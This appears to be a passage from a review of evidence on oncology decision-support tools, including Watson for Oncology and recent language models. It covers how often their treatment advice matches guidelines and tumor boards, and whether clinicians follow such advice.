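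The panel sometimes accepted one regimen and rejected a similar one. For the 75-year-old with stage IIB lung cancer described earlier, it accepted Watson's recommendation of cisplatin with paclitaxel. For another patient of the same age and stage, Watson suggested cisplatin with etoposide, which the panel called unacceptable because of its toxicity at that age. Oncologists who thought this patient unusually fit might have disagreed, but the case is one of the 47 counted against Watson.

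In July 2018 STAT described internal IBM slides from the previous year that listed unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson. In one example, Watson suggested a combination that included bevacizumab, which can cause serious bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was part of testing and not advice for a real patient. Because these examples were chosen for the slides, they don't show how often Watson gave such advice.

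The Bangkok panel, however, made a similar objection when it rejected Watson's suggestion of cisplatin, pemetrexed and bevacizumab for a patient with stage IV lung cancer, citing the risk of bleeding and the price. For another patient with the same stage of disease, the panel accepted the same three drugs and rejected the clinician's choice of radiation to relieve symptoms, so its objection was not to the combination itself.

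### Language models compared with guidelines

Most of the recent research is on large language models. In an often-cited early study, Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023 and found that roughly a third of its recommendations did not align with NCCN guidelines, according to *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old.

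Newer models' scores look even worse in the largest recent test. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to turn 69 NCCN guidelines into 1,586 questions and tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 37% correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 16%. For 36% of the questions, no model gave a correct answer.

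The best model's 63% failure rate is not a rate of nonstandard treatment, because in about 84% of the questions the right response was to ask for more information before acting. Typically, a patient has metastatic colorectal cancer but the question omits their RAS and BRAF mutation status, which a doctor needs to know before choosing certain antibodies. Partly correct answers also didn't count toward the model's 37% score. Two oncologists who checked a sample agreed with 93% of the scoring program's scores, so the low scores reflect real failures. These are mostly failures to identify missing information or the part of the guideline that applies, which an exam-style question about the best drug would not reveal.

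In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) chose 30 patients at a German hospital who had undergone surgery for pancreatic, stomach or colorectal cancer, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking what treatment should follow. The model had the guideline documents but no internet access. The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority answer. That answer fully matched the German guidelines for 21 patients (70%), differed in a detail such as the length of treatment for four, and differed in the main treatment for five.

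The hospital's tumor board also matched the guidelines for 21 of the 30 patients. The model therefore matched them as often as the specialists did, although 30 patients are too few to rule out a sizable difference.

Of the 90 individual outputs, 14 (16%) were classed as major deviations. In six of those, the model recommended treatment after surgery where the guideline leaves the choice between treatment and observation open. If the guideline allows both, those six recommendations were standard, and the rate of major deviations falls to 8 in 90 (9%). Krollmann and colleagues used one surgical oncologist's reading of the guideline as the reference, which is unsuitable when the guideline permits two answers.

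### Language models compared with tumor boards

Other researchers use the tumor board's own decision as the reference. Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026) did this in Aachen in *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*. In *When AI joins the table*, Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026) had experts score how well GPT-4o's advice on soft tissue sarcoma, a rare group of cancers, matched the board's decisions in Tübingen. Others ask experts to grade the board and the model side by side. Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) did this for consecutive cases in Split, Croatia, in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* used the same method for gynecologic cancers.

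| Study | Models | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palzer and colleagues | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100, liver and bile duct | Matched the board in 73% and 47% |
| Dehdab and colleagues | GPT-4o | 138, sarcoma | Type of treatment fully in line with the board in 64%, partly in 25%, inappropriate in 12% |
| Viculin and colleagues | GPT-5-Thinking; DeepSeek-v3-r1 | 100, lung | Average grades of 4.8–4.9 and 4.5–4.6 out of 5; board 4.1–4.3 |
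| *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* | ChatGPT-5 | 242, gynecologic | "Completely appropriate" in 57% of ratings; board 71% |

The gap between the two models in Aachen arose because Claude often asked for further tests before committing to a treatment, and each request counted as a mismatch unless the board had also wanted tests. Claude asked for tests in 39 of the 100 cases. Among the 50 patients with bile duct cancer, it did so 22 times and the board three times. Claude may have been too cautious, or the board may have known things that weren't in the written summary, and the match rate can't show which. In Zhang and colleagues' test, where asking for more information was usually right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first.

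Experts preferred the model in Split and the board in the gynecologic study. The Split result is less impressive than it looks, partly because a model's grade was the average of its grades for scans, laboratory tests and treatment, while the board received one overall grade. GPT-5-Thinking got its highest grades for laboratory tests. Its treatment grade averaged 4.46 in the second half of the study, close to the board's overall 4.34. Viculin and colleagues point out that a model can produce a full checklist, which may earn high grades on a form like theirs. The graders didn't know the source of each answer, but a long checklist is probably easy to tell from a board's notes. The two graders gave the board the same grade in only 31% of cases before they discussed their differences.

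### Unsafe advice

Some departures were plainly errors. Viculin and colleagues reviewed every case where a model scored 2 or less for treatment advice or overall usefulness, which they took to indicate inadequate or unsafe advice. GPT-5-Thinking had 3 such cases in 100 and DeepSeek-v3-r1 had 16. In one case, a model recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a clot in a major blood vessel, without mentioning the danger. In another, a model suggested a regimen suited to slow-growing neuroendocrine tumors for a patient with a fast-growing one. The board received only one overall grade, so there is no equivalent count of its unsafe decisions.

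Graders in the gynecologic study gave one of the two lowest scores to 5.0% of ChatGPT-5's recommendations and to 1.4% of the board's.

When GPT-4o recommended chemotherapy for sarcoma, the regimen was incorrect or nonstandard in 18 of 64 cases (28%). The experts also found two cases in which the model had invented facts about the patient. In one, it wrongly assumed that the patient had had surgery and recommended postoperative radiation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models.

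Zhang and colleagues also counted dangerous errors in which a model committed to an action when the guideline required it to stop, or picked a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made these errors on about 21% of the guideline questions, and the other seven models on 4% to 8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made them far more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost never asked for the evidence needed to choose between two pathways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the guidelines, but in 6% of a separate set of 419 published colorectal cancer cases, it recommended a drug that the reference answer ruled out, the highest rate of the nine models.

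These are judgments about the models' written advice, since no patient in these studies received treatment because of it. A clinician might have caught the aneurysm, and some of the premature commitments might have turned out to be right once the missing result arrived.

The same model can also give different advice on the same patient. ChatGPT-5's recommendations were fully reproducible for only 37% of the gynecologic patients, and a third of the variable cases involved the choice of drug treatment. GPT-5.4 Thinking gave three consistent answers in 68% of Krollmann and colleagues' comparisons. Palzer and colleagues and Viculin and colleagues ran each case only once, so their results can't show how many of the matches would recur if the cases were run again.

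### Routine and complex cases

Models do better when the guideline leads to one clear answer. In Krollmann and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 Thinking matched the guidelines for all 10 patients with stage I cancer and for 11 of the 20 with more advanced disease. It did worst in colorectal cancer, where it matched them for 5 of 10 patients. Most patients whose pancreatic cancer has not spread should have chemotherapy after surgery, but the decision after colon cancer surgery depends on several factors, including mismatch repair status, the tumor's appearance under the microscope and any earlier treatment.

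The gynecologic study likewise found ChatGPT-5 significantly worse in advanced disease, genetic testing, the use of new drugs and fertility-preserving treatment. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* found that GPT-5.5 came closer to the specialists on drug treatment based on the tumor's biology than on surgery.

On Zhang and colleagues' questions, the best score was 50% when models had to handle several permitted options at one point in a guideline. The best score was 14% when they had to recognize that the patient now belonged in another part of the guideline, and six of the nine models scored below 3%. For example, when a woman's breast cancer has spread to her brain, her care has to move from the section on drug treatment to the one on brain metastases. Incomplete records cause similar trouble. In Split, the models tended to suggest more aggressive treatment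 when it was uncertain whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, without first recommending the test that would show whether it had.

Tumor boards depart from guidelines in difficult cases too. Krollmann and colleagues' totals allow a comparison of the model and the board patient by patient:

| | Board matched guideline | Board deviated |
|---|---|---|
| Model matched guideline | 17 | 4 |
| Model deviated | 4 | 5 |

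The model deviated from the guideline for 4 of the 21 patients for whom the board followed it (19%), and for 5 of the 9 for whom the board did not (56%). The model departed in a major way while the board adhered fully in only one case. So part of the drop in complex cases probably comes from the cases themselves, where a guideline may fit badly or allow several answers. The model's deviations may still be mistakes, even when the board also deviated. A board may depart because it knows that the patient is frail or has refused chemotherapy, while a model given only a written summary may depart on the same patient for no good reason.

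### Agreement and survival in liver cancer

Comparing survival seems to avoid the problem of choosing a reference, because if patients whose treatment matched a model's advice lived longer, the advice might be good whatever the guideline or the board preferred. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, tried this with 13,614 patients with the most common form of liver cancer, drawn from a Korean national registry. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each patient's recorded details and the American and European guidelines in force at the time of diagnosis, and asked for the single best treatment.

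The models' choices matched the actual treatment in only 27% to 33% of cases. In early disease, patients whose treatment matched a model's choice lived longer. For matches with GPT-4o, their death rate at any given time was 26% lower than other patients' (hazard ratio 0.74). In advanced disease, patients whose treatment matched had a higher death rate than other patients, by 65% for matches with GPT-4o, 59% with Gemini and 48% with Claude.

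The models' advice cannot have harmed these patients, because they were diagnosed between 2008 and 2020 and the researchers didn't query the models until March 2025. The study also can't show whether the treatments the models favored are worse, because doctors had chosen treatments according to how ill the patients were. In advanced disease, the models mostly suggested drugs such as sorafenib, or supportive care alone. Doctors often instead injected chemotherapy into the vessels feeding the tumor and blocked them, particularly when the liver still worked well and the cancer had spread little. Among patients whose treatment matched GPT-4o's advice, 62% had cancer outside the liver, compared with 24% of the others, and their liver function was worse too, so they would probably have died sooner under any treatment.

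An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 100 frail and 100 fitter patients have advanced cancer, and that treatment does not affect their survival. Twenty of the frail patients and 60 of the fitter ones survive a year. Doctors give the model's preferred treatment to 80 of the frail patients and 20 of the fitter ones.

| Invented figures | Treatment matched the model | Treatment did not match |
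|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 80, of whom 16 survive | 20, of whom 4 survive |
| Fitter patients | 20, of whom 12 survive | 80, of whom 48 survive |
| One-year survival | 28% | 52% |

The model's choice appears to cost many lives, although by construction it costs none.

Yang and colleagues adjusted statistically for patients' recorded characteristics. For GPT-4o in advanced disease, this reduced the excess death rate from 127% to 65%, so recorded differences explained much of it. The rest may reflect a real disadvantage of the treatments the models preferred, or it may equally reflect factors the registry didn't record, such as the tumor's exact position, other illnesses or the patient's wishes. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences between patients, not to the models' performance.

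The encouraging result in early disease has the same weakness. Patients whose treatment didn't match GPT-4o's advice were older and had poorer liver function, which is probably why many did not get the surgery it recommended.

Guidelines recommend drug treatment for advanced disease, so when a model suggested a drug and the doctor treated the tumor directly, the doctor had often departed from the guidelines. The low match rate therefore also doesn't mean that the models strayed from guidelines.

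### The limits of concordance

Measuring concordance assumes that the reference is correct, but the references in these studies were often doubtful. In Bangkok, the panel rejected 15% of the clinicians' treatments. In the German study of digestive cancers, the board departed from the guideline in 30% of cases, and Krollmann and colleagues warn against assuming that those departures were errors. Palzer and colleagues state that they did not treat agreement with the board as a measure of correctness.

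References also go out of date. Palzer and colleagues compared recommendations from models released in 2026 with board decisions from 2022 and 2023. If a model recommended a treatment that had become standard since then, the better answer would have counted as a mismatch. A tool with outdated knowledge can also score well because it agrees with the old decisions.

Local habits also distort the agreement figures. A tool that follows one hospital's preferences, as Watson did with Memorial Sloan Kettering's, will score well at hospitals with similar habits and badly elsewhere, even though the quality of its advice is the same. Most studies of Watson, including those with the tumor board at Manipal hospital in India, measured agreement with a single hospital's doctors. Zhang and colleagues used an even stranger standard for their colorectal cases, counting as correct whatever treatment was given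 in a published case report. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so the best model's 34% match rate shows little about whether its recommendations were sound.

High agreement would be a modest achievement even if the reference were perfect. A tool that always matched the specialists at a large cancer center would be valuable to a doctor who has no such colleagues, but the specialists would learn nothing new from it. They can benefit only when the tool disagrees with them and is right.

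The Bangkok figures give a rough idea of the size of that gain, if one accepts the panel's verdicts. The clinicians chose 47 unacceptable treatments, and a tool that always agreed with them would have changed none of these. If they had switched to Watson's option in every disagreement, the number would have risen to 75. Switching only in the 19 pairs where Watson's option alone was acceptable would have reduced it to 28, or 9% of all pairs.

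## Do clinicians follow recommendations for standard treatment?

Clinicians don't carry out every treatment recommendation, even when it comes from a tumor board, where their own colleagues discuss the patient and agree on a treatment. How often they follow tumor boards is therefore a baseline for judging software. *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* (Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 studies, 14 of which examined what happened after the board made its recommendation. Clinicians carried out between 64% and 96% of recommendations.

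In the most recent of these studies, the most common reason for departing from the recommendation was the patient's preference. In other cases, a further test gave different findings, the patient died, or a doctor later changed the plan because of the patient's age or other illnesses. One 2025 study linked 59% of departures to missing documentation, so it is often unclear why clinicians departed from the recommendation, and perhaps whether they did. Another study found that most departures involved the choice between curative and palliative treatment in advanced cancer.

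An adherence rate of 85% for software would therefore be unremarkable. It might also be slightly inflated compared with tumor-board rates, because tumor-board studies usually measure adherence by the treatment the patient received. Most software studies stop when the clinician makes a decision or places an order, so a patient who later refuses the treatment doesn't lower the rate.

Discussion by a board also changed treatment plans, in 11% to 72% of cases across the studies that Schweiger and colleagues reviewed. In one study, plans changed more often when the doctor presenting the case had less than 15 years of experience.

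### Tools that apply a guideline

The best-controlled experiment on cancer guideline software concerns diagnosis, not treatment. For *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (2006), Patkar, Hurt and colleagues recruited 24 clinicians who ran UK clinics for patients with breast symptoms. For each simulated patient, the clinician assessed the genetic risk, chose the scans and type of biopsy, and decided whether to refer or discharge her. The software listed the same options whether decision support was on or off, but when it was on, the software also put a green tick beside the recommended options and a red cross beside the others.

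Each clinician worked through five patients with support and five different ones without it, for a total of 120 patient journeys in each condition. The researchers balanced the order and the sets of cases, so neither practice nor an easier set should explain the result.

| Journeys with at least one such departure from the guidelines | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| Any departure | 60 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
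| Potentially harmful | 16 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Potentially harmful, and the patient had been discharged | 10 of 120 | 1 of 120 |

The paper's abstract describes the first row as "60 out of 120 errors" and "16 out of 120 errors", but 120 is the number of journeys. Each journey had four decisions, so the error rates per decision were lower than 50% and 13%. They would be about 16% and 4% if errors were independent and equally likely at each decision. Many of the departures were minor, such as sending a low-risk patient to a geneticist. The potentially harmful ones included failing to biopsy a lump that the clinician could feel but the scans did not show.

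The experiment can't show how clinicians would respond to wrong advice, which is a large limitation. An expert panel determined the right answers, and the software reproduced the panel's recommendations exactly in all 15 test cases, so clinicians with support switched on always saw the right answer. They mostly accepted it, but departed from it at some point in 16 journeys. The 24 participants were also volunteers from the 36 clinicians the researchers approached, and they may have been more comfortable with computers than their colleagues.

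Studies of treatment decisions involved real patients but had weaker designs. *The Effect of Higher Level Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Klarenbeek, Weekenstroo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies of cancer software. Three measured whether treatment decisions for breast or prostate cancer followed a guideline. Two tested OncoDoc or OncoDoc2, the French decision trees for breast cancer, and the third tested software in the Lorraine region of France.

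| Study | Patients without the tool | Patients with it | Compliant without | Compliant with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OncoDoc, 2001 | 127 | The same 127 | 61% | 85% |
| OncoDoc2, 2007 | 139 | 177 | 79% | 93% |
| Lorraine, breast cancer, 2003 | 320 | 270 | 78% | 87% |
| Lorraine, prostate cancer, 2003 | 188 | 129 | 87% | 90% |

The prostate result could easily be due to chance. The Lorraine researchers thought prostate cancer decisions were simpler. Clinicians also already followed the guideline in 87% of cases, so a tool had little to correct.

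The 2001 study is the most informative of these because it recorded a decision for each patient before and after the clinicians used OncoDoc. They changed 39 of the 127 decisions (31%), and the number that complied with the guideline rose from 78 to 108. Of the 49 decisions that did not comply at first, the clinicians therefore made at least 30 compliant. They left up to 19 unchanged, and the percentages don't show how many of those were made for a good reason.

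The 2007 study and the Lorraine study compared patients treated before the software was introduced with different patients treated afterward, so anything else that changed in between could have contributed to the gain. OncoDoc's developers ran both OncoDoc studies.

Later results for OncoDoc2 were less favorable. Klarenbeek and colleagues report that its developers checked the answers tumor boards had entered into the decision tree and found them correct in 34% of cases and incorrect in 37%. The boards hadn't used the tool in the remaining cases. Decisions complied with the guideline 94% of the time after correct answers, 80% after incorrect answers, and 90% without the tool. Overall compliance when boards used the tool was therefore about 87%, lower than when they didn't.

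The developers concluded that not using the tool was better than using it badly. This is plausible, since a board that enters a wrong answer can depart from the guideline by following the tool's recommendation. However, boards probably made more mistakes in complicated cases, where they might have departed from the guideline anyway, and they may have skipped the tool when a case was simple. The comparison can't separate the effect of misusing the tool from these differences between cases.

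Some of the same researchers worked on the guideline module of DESIREE, the European breast cancer project. Lukac and colleagues report that when tumor boards changed a decision after using this module, the new decision was better than the old one in 75% of cases. That percentage covers only the changed decisions, so a board that changed 4 decisions in 100 and improved 3 would have the same percentage as one that changed 40 and improved 30. The other quarter of the changes brought no improvement, and some may have made the decision worse.

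### Pathway software

Pathway studies have far more data because the software records every order placed through it. But they measure whether clinicians follow the pathway, and off-pathway treatment can still be standard.

Texas Oncology, a large network of community practices, added a pathway tool to its electronic health record and compared physicians' treatment choices before and after, between January 2014 and May 2016. The study covered nine practices, 633 physicians and more than 30,000 treatment decisions. Pathway compliance was 58% before the tool and 72% after it, according to Caffrey (2020), *Clinical Decision Tools Within EHR That "Nudge" vs "Force" Boost Pathway Compliance*.

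These figures are the shares of physicians who followed the pathways in at least 75% of their decisions, the network's benchmark, rather than adherence rates. Patt reports in *Nudging Quality Improvement In Cancer Care* that 327 of 560 physicians met the benchmark before the tool was introduced and 402 did afterward. The net gain of 75 physicians could reflect a large or small change in prescribing, because a physician whose adherence rose from 74% to 76% would newly meet the benchmark, while one whose adherence rose from 30% to 70% would not.

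The study had no comparison group of practices without the tool. *Characteristics and impact of interventions to support healthcare providers’ compliance* describes a randomized trial that shows why this matters. Primary care practices in Philadelphia received feedback and bonuses for following cancer screening guidelines, and their screening rates doubled, but so did the control group's. Without the control group, the feedback and bonuses would have looked effective. Physicians in Texas, too, may have been adopting the pathways even without the tool. Texas Oncology and US Oncology, the larger network behind it, paid for the study, and *Driving quality improvement*, by Patt, He and colleagues, lists several authors who worked for US Oncology or its owner, McKesson.

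*Can We Fill in the Gaps?* reports how often clinicians followed recommendations in Flatiron Assist, the tool that labels drug regimens as clinicians order them. When an NCCN-preferred regimen existed for the patient's situation, clinicians chose it for 86.5% of orders. At sites with their own lists, they chose a locally preferred regimen for 84.7%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so clinicians seem to have accepted their practice's preferences about as readily as NCCN's.

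Both rates leave out the orders for which no preferred regimen existed. At the sites that displayed NCCN's preferences, preferred regimens made up only about half of all orders in the study. Many of the other orders may still have been for standard treatment.

Both rates also cover only orders placed through the tool. Suppose, hypothetically, that clinicians place 80 of 100 orders through it and choose the preferred regimen for 69 of them, or 86%. They place the other 20 elsewhere, often because they already know they want a different regimen, and only 8 of those are for the preferred one. Adherence across all 100 orders is then 77%. Flatiron's researchers had no data on orders placed outside the tool. They also didn't measure what clinicians would have ordered without the labels, so the study can't show how many choices the labels changed.

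A second Flatiron study did compare orders before and after adoption of the tool. *Results Presented at NCCN Conference Highlight Value of Clinical Decision Support* (Caffrey, 2023) reports that the number of different regimens ordered by 57 prescribers at a New York practice fell by 44% after the practice adopted the tool in May 2020. But a practice can shorten its list of regimens by dropping unusual standard treatments as well as nonstandard ones. New drugs and staff changes during the five-year study could also have shortened the list, and the researchers could not isolate such causes.

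Pathway rates also depend on what counts as staying on the pathway. City of Hope, a cancer center in California, adopted pathway software for its medical oncologists in 2017. The center counts a decision to enroll a patient in a clinical trial, or not to treat, as on-pathway, according to *Integrating Academic and Community Cancer Care and Research through Multidisciplinary Oncology Pathways*. This is sensible, because neither decision is a lapse, but a center that counted them differently would report a lower rate for the same care.

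City of Hope expected at least 80% of treatment choices to follow the pathway for most cancers, but it set no target for individual doctors. Its doctors typically left the pathway because of new data it didn't yet include, an unusual patient, or the patient's wishes. A rate near 100% would be a bad sign in such a program because it would suggest that doctors had stopped making these exceptions.

### Watson and oncologists outside their specialty

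McNamara and colleagues tested whether Watson for Oncology changes the treatment choices of non-specialists more than those of specialists. They wrote up the cases of 88 postmenopausal women with breast cancer from a referral center in New Jersey. Three breast cancer specialists and ten other oncologists from the center each chose treatments for some of the cases, then chose again after seeing Watson's colored options in the combined display with Cota's patient data.

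| Watson's label for the chosen treatment | Non-specialists, before | Non-specialists, after | Specialists, before | Specialists, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 212 (62.5%) | 298 (87.9%) | 63 (80.8%) | 63 (80.8%) |
| For consideration | 44 (13.0%) | 25 (7.4%) | 7 (9.0%) | 6 (7.7%) |
| Not recommended | 83 (24.5%) | 16 (4.7%) | 8 (10.3%) | 9 (11.5%) |
| Choices | 339 | 339 | 78 | 78 |

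The non-specialists abandoned at least 67 of the 83 treatments that Watson labeled "not recommended". They changed their choice in about 39% of cases, while the specialists did so in 6.4%, or 5 of 78, and ended with one more "not recommended" treatment than they had started with. (The paper's conclusion gives 75.5% and 95.3% as the non-specialists' rates for "recommended" options, but those figures also include the "for consideration" ones.)

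No group of doctors looked at the cases a second time without Watson, so some of the change may have come from thinking again. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the specialists also had a second look and hardly changed anything, although they had fewer doubtful choices to reconsider. The non-specialists didn't have the time they would normally take to look up a treatment. In practice, some of them would have found the recommended option without Watson, so the tool would contribute less.

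The study does not clearly show whether the changes improved treatment, because it measured agreement with Watson's own labels. Those labels reflected Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences, so a doctor's switch to a green option counted as an improvement by definition. For 17 of the 88 women, Watson did not recommend the treatment that similar patients at 30 US cancer centers had most often received. McNamara and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM or Cota, take this as evidence that oncologists need decision support, but it could equally mean that Watson labeled some commonly used treatments red.

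Before seeing Watson's output, breast cancer specialists had chosen options it labeled "recommended" or "for consideration" in 88% of 223 case reviews. Non-specialists who switched to those options were therefore often switching to what a specialist would do, and the changes were probably an improvement on the whole.

But the non-specialists ended up choosing "not recommended" treatments in under 5% of cases, less than half the specialists' rate, so they agreed with Watson more than the specialists did.

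Most of the specialists' disagreements with Watson involved a few patients. Seven of the 88 women accounted for 16 of the 27 "not recommended" choices in the larger set of reviews. For an 85-year-old woman whose cancer had spread to at least five lymph nodes, Watson recommended hormone therapy and all three specialists chose chemotherapy. For a 77-year-old with a small tumor and no affected nodes, Watson recommended chemotherapy and two of the specialists chose hormone therapy. Seeing Watson's options didn't change the specialists' minds in these cases. McNamara and colleagues suggest that either Watson needed more training or the center had its own biases.

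The non-specialists were also an odd group to test. Six of the ten treated blood cancers and three others specialized in lung, digestive or urological cancers, so at a large center they would presumably refer a woman with breast cancer to a colleague. Only one was a general oncologist, the kind of doctor who might have to choose her treatment in a small practice. McNamara and colleagues mention another study that comes closer to that situation. Health professionals entered metastatic breast cancer test cases into an online tool, and 51% of the oncologists whose plans differed from the experts' advice said they would change their plans. That is well below the rate at which the New Jersey doctors gave up red options.

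Watson may have had much less effect on decisions about actual patients. Lukac and colleagues describe a study in China in which doctors changed 105 of 1,977 breast cancer decisions (5%) after using it, and their adherence to NCCN guidelines rose only slightly.

### When a departure triggers an insurer's review

Some tools make it harder for doctors to refuse the recommendation. Many US insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they pay for it, and some build their preferred treatments into the software doctors use to request approval.

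Neighborhood Health Plan of Rhode Island did this for breast radiotherapy with New Century Health, a company that manages specialty care for insurers. Trials support giving many women with early breast cancer a shorter course, with fewer but larger doses, and guidelines recommend it for certain patients, but doctors had been slow to adopt it. Caffrey reports that doctors who accepted the shorter course received automatic approval, while those who wanted something else first had to discuss the case with a radiation oncologist acting as reviewer.

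At the start, doctors said they intended to give the shorter course to 17 of 43 eligible patients (40%). The share rose to 54% (50 of 93) by the end of 2021 and to 61% (33 of 54) in the first seven months of 2022. These numbers are small, and there was no comparison with doctors outside the program, who may also have been moving toward shorter courses. The treatment patients received may also have differed from what their doctors intended.

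A rise like this can have several causes, and authorization records don't show which ones contributed. Some doctors may have learned about the evidence from the software, while the reviewer may have convinced others who doubted it. Others may have remained unconvinced but chosen the shorter course to avoid a phone call or a delay for the patient.

Suppose doctors in a hypothetical program favor the recommended shorter course for 60 of 100 patients and a longer one for the other 40. For 25 of those 40, they choose the shorter course anyway to avoid an argument with the insurer. Adherence would be 85%, although no doctor had changed their opinion. To find out how many doctors were persuaded, researchers could record each doctor's preference before and after the recommendation appeared, or check whether adherence fell after the insurer stopped its reviews.

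Patients may still benefit when a doctor reluctantly follows a sound recommendation, and the recommendation seems to have been sound for many of these women. But the same pressure would also apply to doctors who had a good reason to depart from it, and if they complied, the adherence rate would rise too. In Rhode Island, doctors still planned something other than the shorter course for 21 of the 54 eligible patients in 2022, so the prospect of a review didn't stop every departure.

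### Guideline adherence and patient outcomes

Systematic reviews mostly agree that decision-support tools increase adherence to cancer guidelines, and that the evidence for this is poor. Klarenbeek and colleagues screened more than 11,000 records and included nine studies. All nine compared results before and after a tool's introduction, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias critical in six and serious in three. *Characteristics and impact of interventions to support healthcare providers’ compliance*, the review of breast cancer care, found 12 studies of decision-support software, none with a control group and nearly all on French tools by OncoDoc's developers. *Clinical Decision Support Systems in Breast Cancer*, which covered 17 papers published up to 2019, noted that researchers had shown such software to be effective in areas like heart disease but not yet in breast cancer treatment.

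The reviews report even less about patients' health. None of the 35 studies in the breast cancer review measured it, whether or not they concerned software. Klarenbeek and colleagues found no significant effect on clinical outcomes, but only two of their nine studies tested directly whether a tool made patients better off, and both concerned pain relief. In one of these, the share of patients leaving the hospital with pain treatment that departed from guidelines fell from 74% before the tool was introduced to 14% afterward. Pain scores at rest were 2.4 before and 2.0 after, and scores during activity were 4.0 in both groups. The large change in adherence brought no clear reduction in pain, though with 50 patients in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

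Four other studies tested whether clinicians could do less without harming patients. At the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, the average cost of the first year of care for advanced lung cancer fell from about $69,000 to $52,000 after the institute introduced pathways. Median survival was 10.7 months before and 11.2 months after, a difference that may be due to chance. Two studies found that doctors gave fewer patients a drug that protects against infection during chemotherapy, with no significant rise in the complication it prevents. These results are useful to hospitals, insurers, and patients who avoid a drug they don't need, but they don't show that patients lived longer.

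Patients who receive guideline treatment tend to live longer. A meta-analysis of European breast cancer studies, cited in the breast cancer review, found that these patients' death rate at any given time was 33% lower than other patients'. As in the Korean liver cancer study, part of that difference must reflect which patients get the treatment.

Even if the treatment explained all of the difference in survival, a study of a tool would need to be very large to detect the benefit. Suppose software raises adherence from 79% to 93%, as in the 2007 study of OncoDoc2. Only 14 patients in 100 would receive different treatment, and the overall death rate would fall by about 6%. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups shows that researchers would need to observe roughly 7,000 deaths to detect a difference that small reliably, while the OncoDoc2 study had 316 patients.

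## Do clinicians follow recommendations that depart from the standard or from their own plan?

No published study appears to have tested this directly by giving practicing oncologists the same cases, randomly assigning them to see either a standard or a nonstandard recommendation from a tool, and recording which treatment each oncologist then chose. The available evidence comes from physicians who judged another doctor's decision, a survey, a nonrandomized experiment on radiation doses, and tumor boards that saw a tool's advice after they had decided.

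Most of this evidence concerns advice that differed from the clinician's own plan, and such advice may be standard. The non-specialists in New Jersey, for example, often switched to what a specialist would have chosen. Therefore, even if clinicians often change their plans, this doesn't show that they accept nonstandard treatment.

### Opinions about accepting nonstandard advice

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the direct test. It randomly varied whether the advice was standard, but the physicians judged another doctor's decision instead of making their own. Each of 248 German physicians read one version of a story in which a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer consults the hospital's AI system. The system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or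 a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. In every version, the treatment harms the patient. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had earlier used the same story with US adults. In that version, the standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the nonstandard dose was five times as much, 4,500 mg.

The physicians rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

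| AI recommended | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 6.03 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the doctor who accepted the nonstandard dose, an obvious slip on a 7-point scale.)

In both the version rated 5.31 and the version rated 6.07, the patient received a nonstandard dose and was harmed. The physicians found this dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor had chosen it over the AI's standard recommendation, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.01).

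When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the physicians rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two ratings statistically equivalent, but their test counted any gap of up to half a standard deviation, about 0.7 points, as equivalent. The confidence interval extended to 0.67 points in favor of accepting, so the physicians may have modestly preferred accepting the dose.

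The experiment suggests that German physicians don't see accepting nonstandard advice as unreasonable in itself. These ratings don't show what the physicians would have prescribed, because a physician can consider a colleague's decision defensible and still refuse to give a patient an unusual dose.

Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, asked 204 US oncologists what they would do if an FDA-approved AI model selected a different regimen from the one they had planned to recommend. The most common response, from 75 oncologists (37%), was to present both options and let the patient decide. Oncologists in academic practice had about three times the odds of others of choosing the AI's regimen over their own.

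The scenario described the AI's regimen as different, not as nonstandard, so some oncologists may have pictured a choice between two guideline options. The survey ran from late 2022 to mid-2023, and opinions may have changed since.

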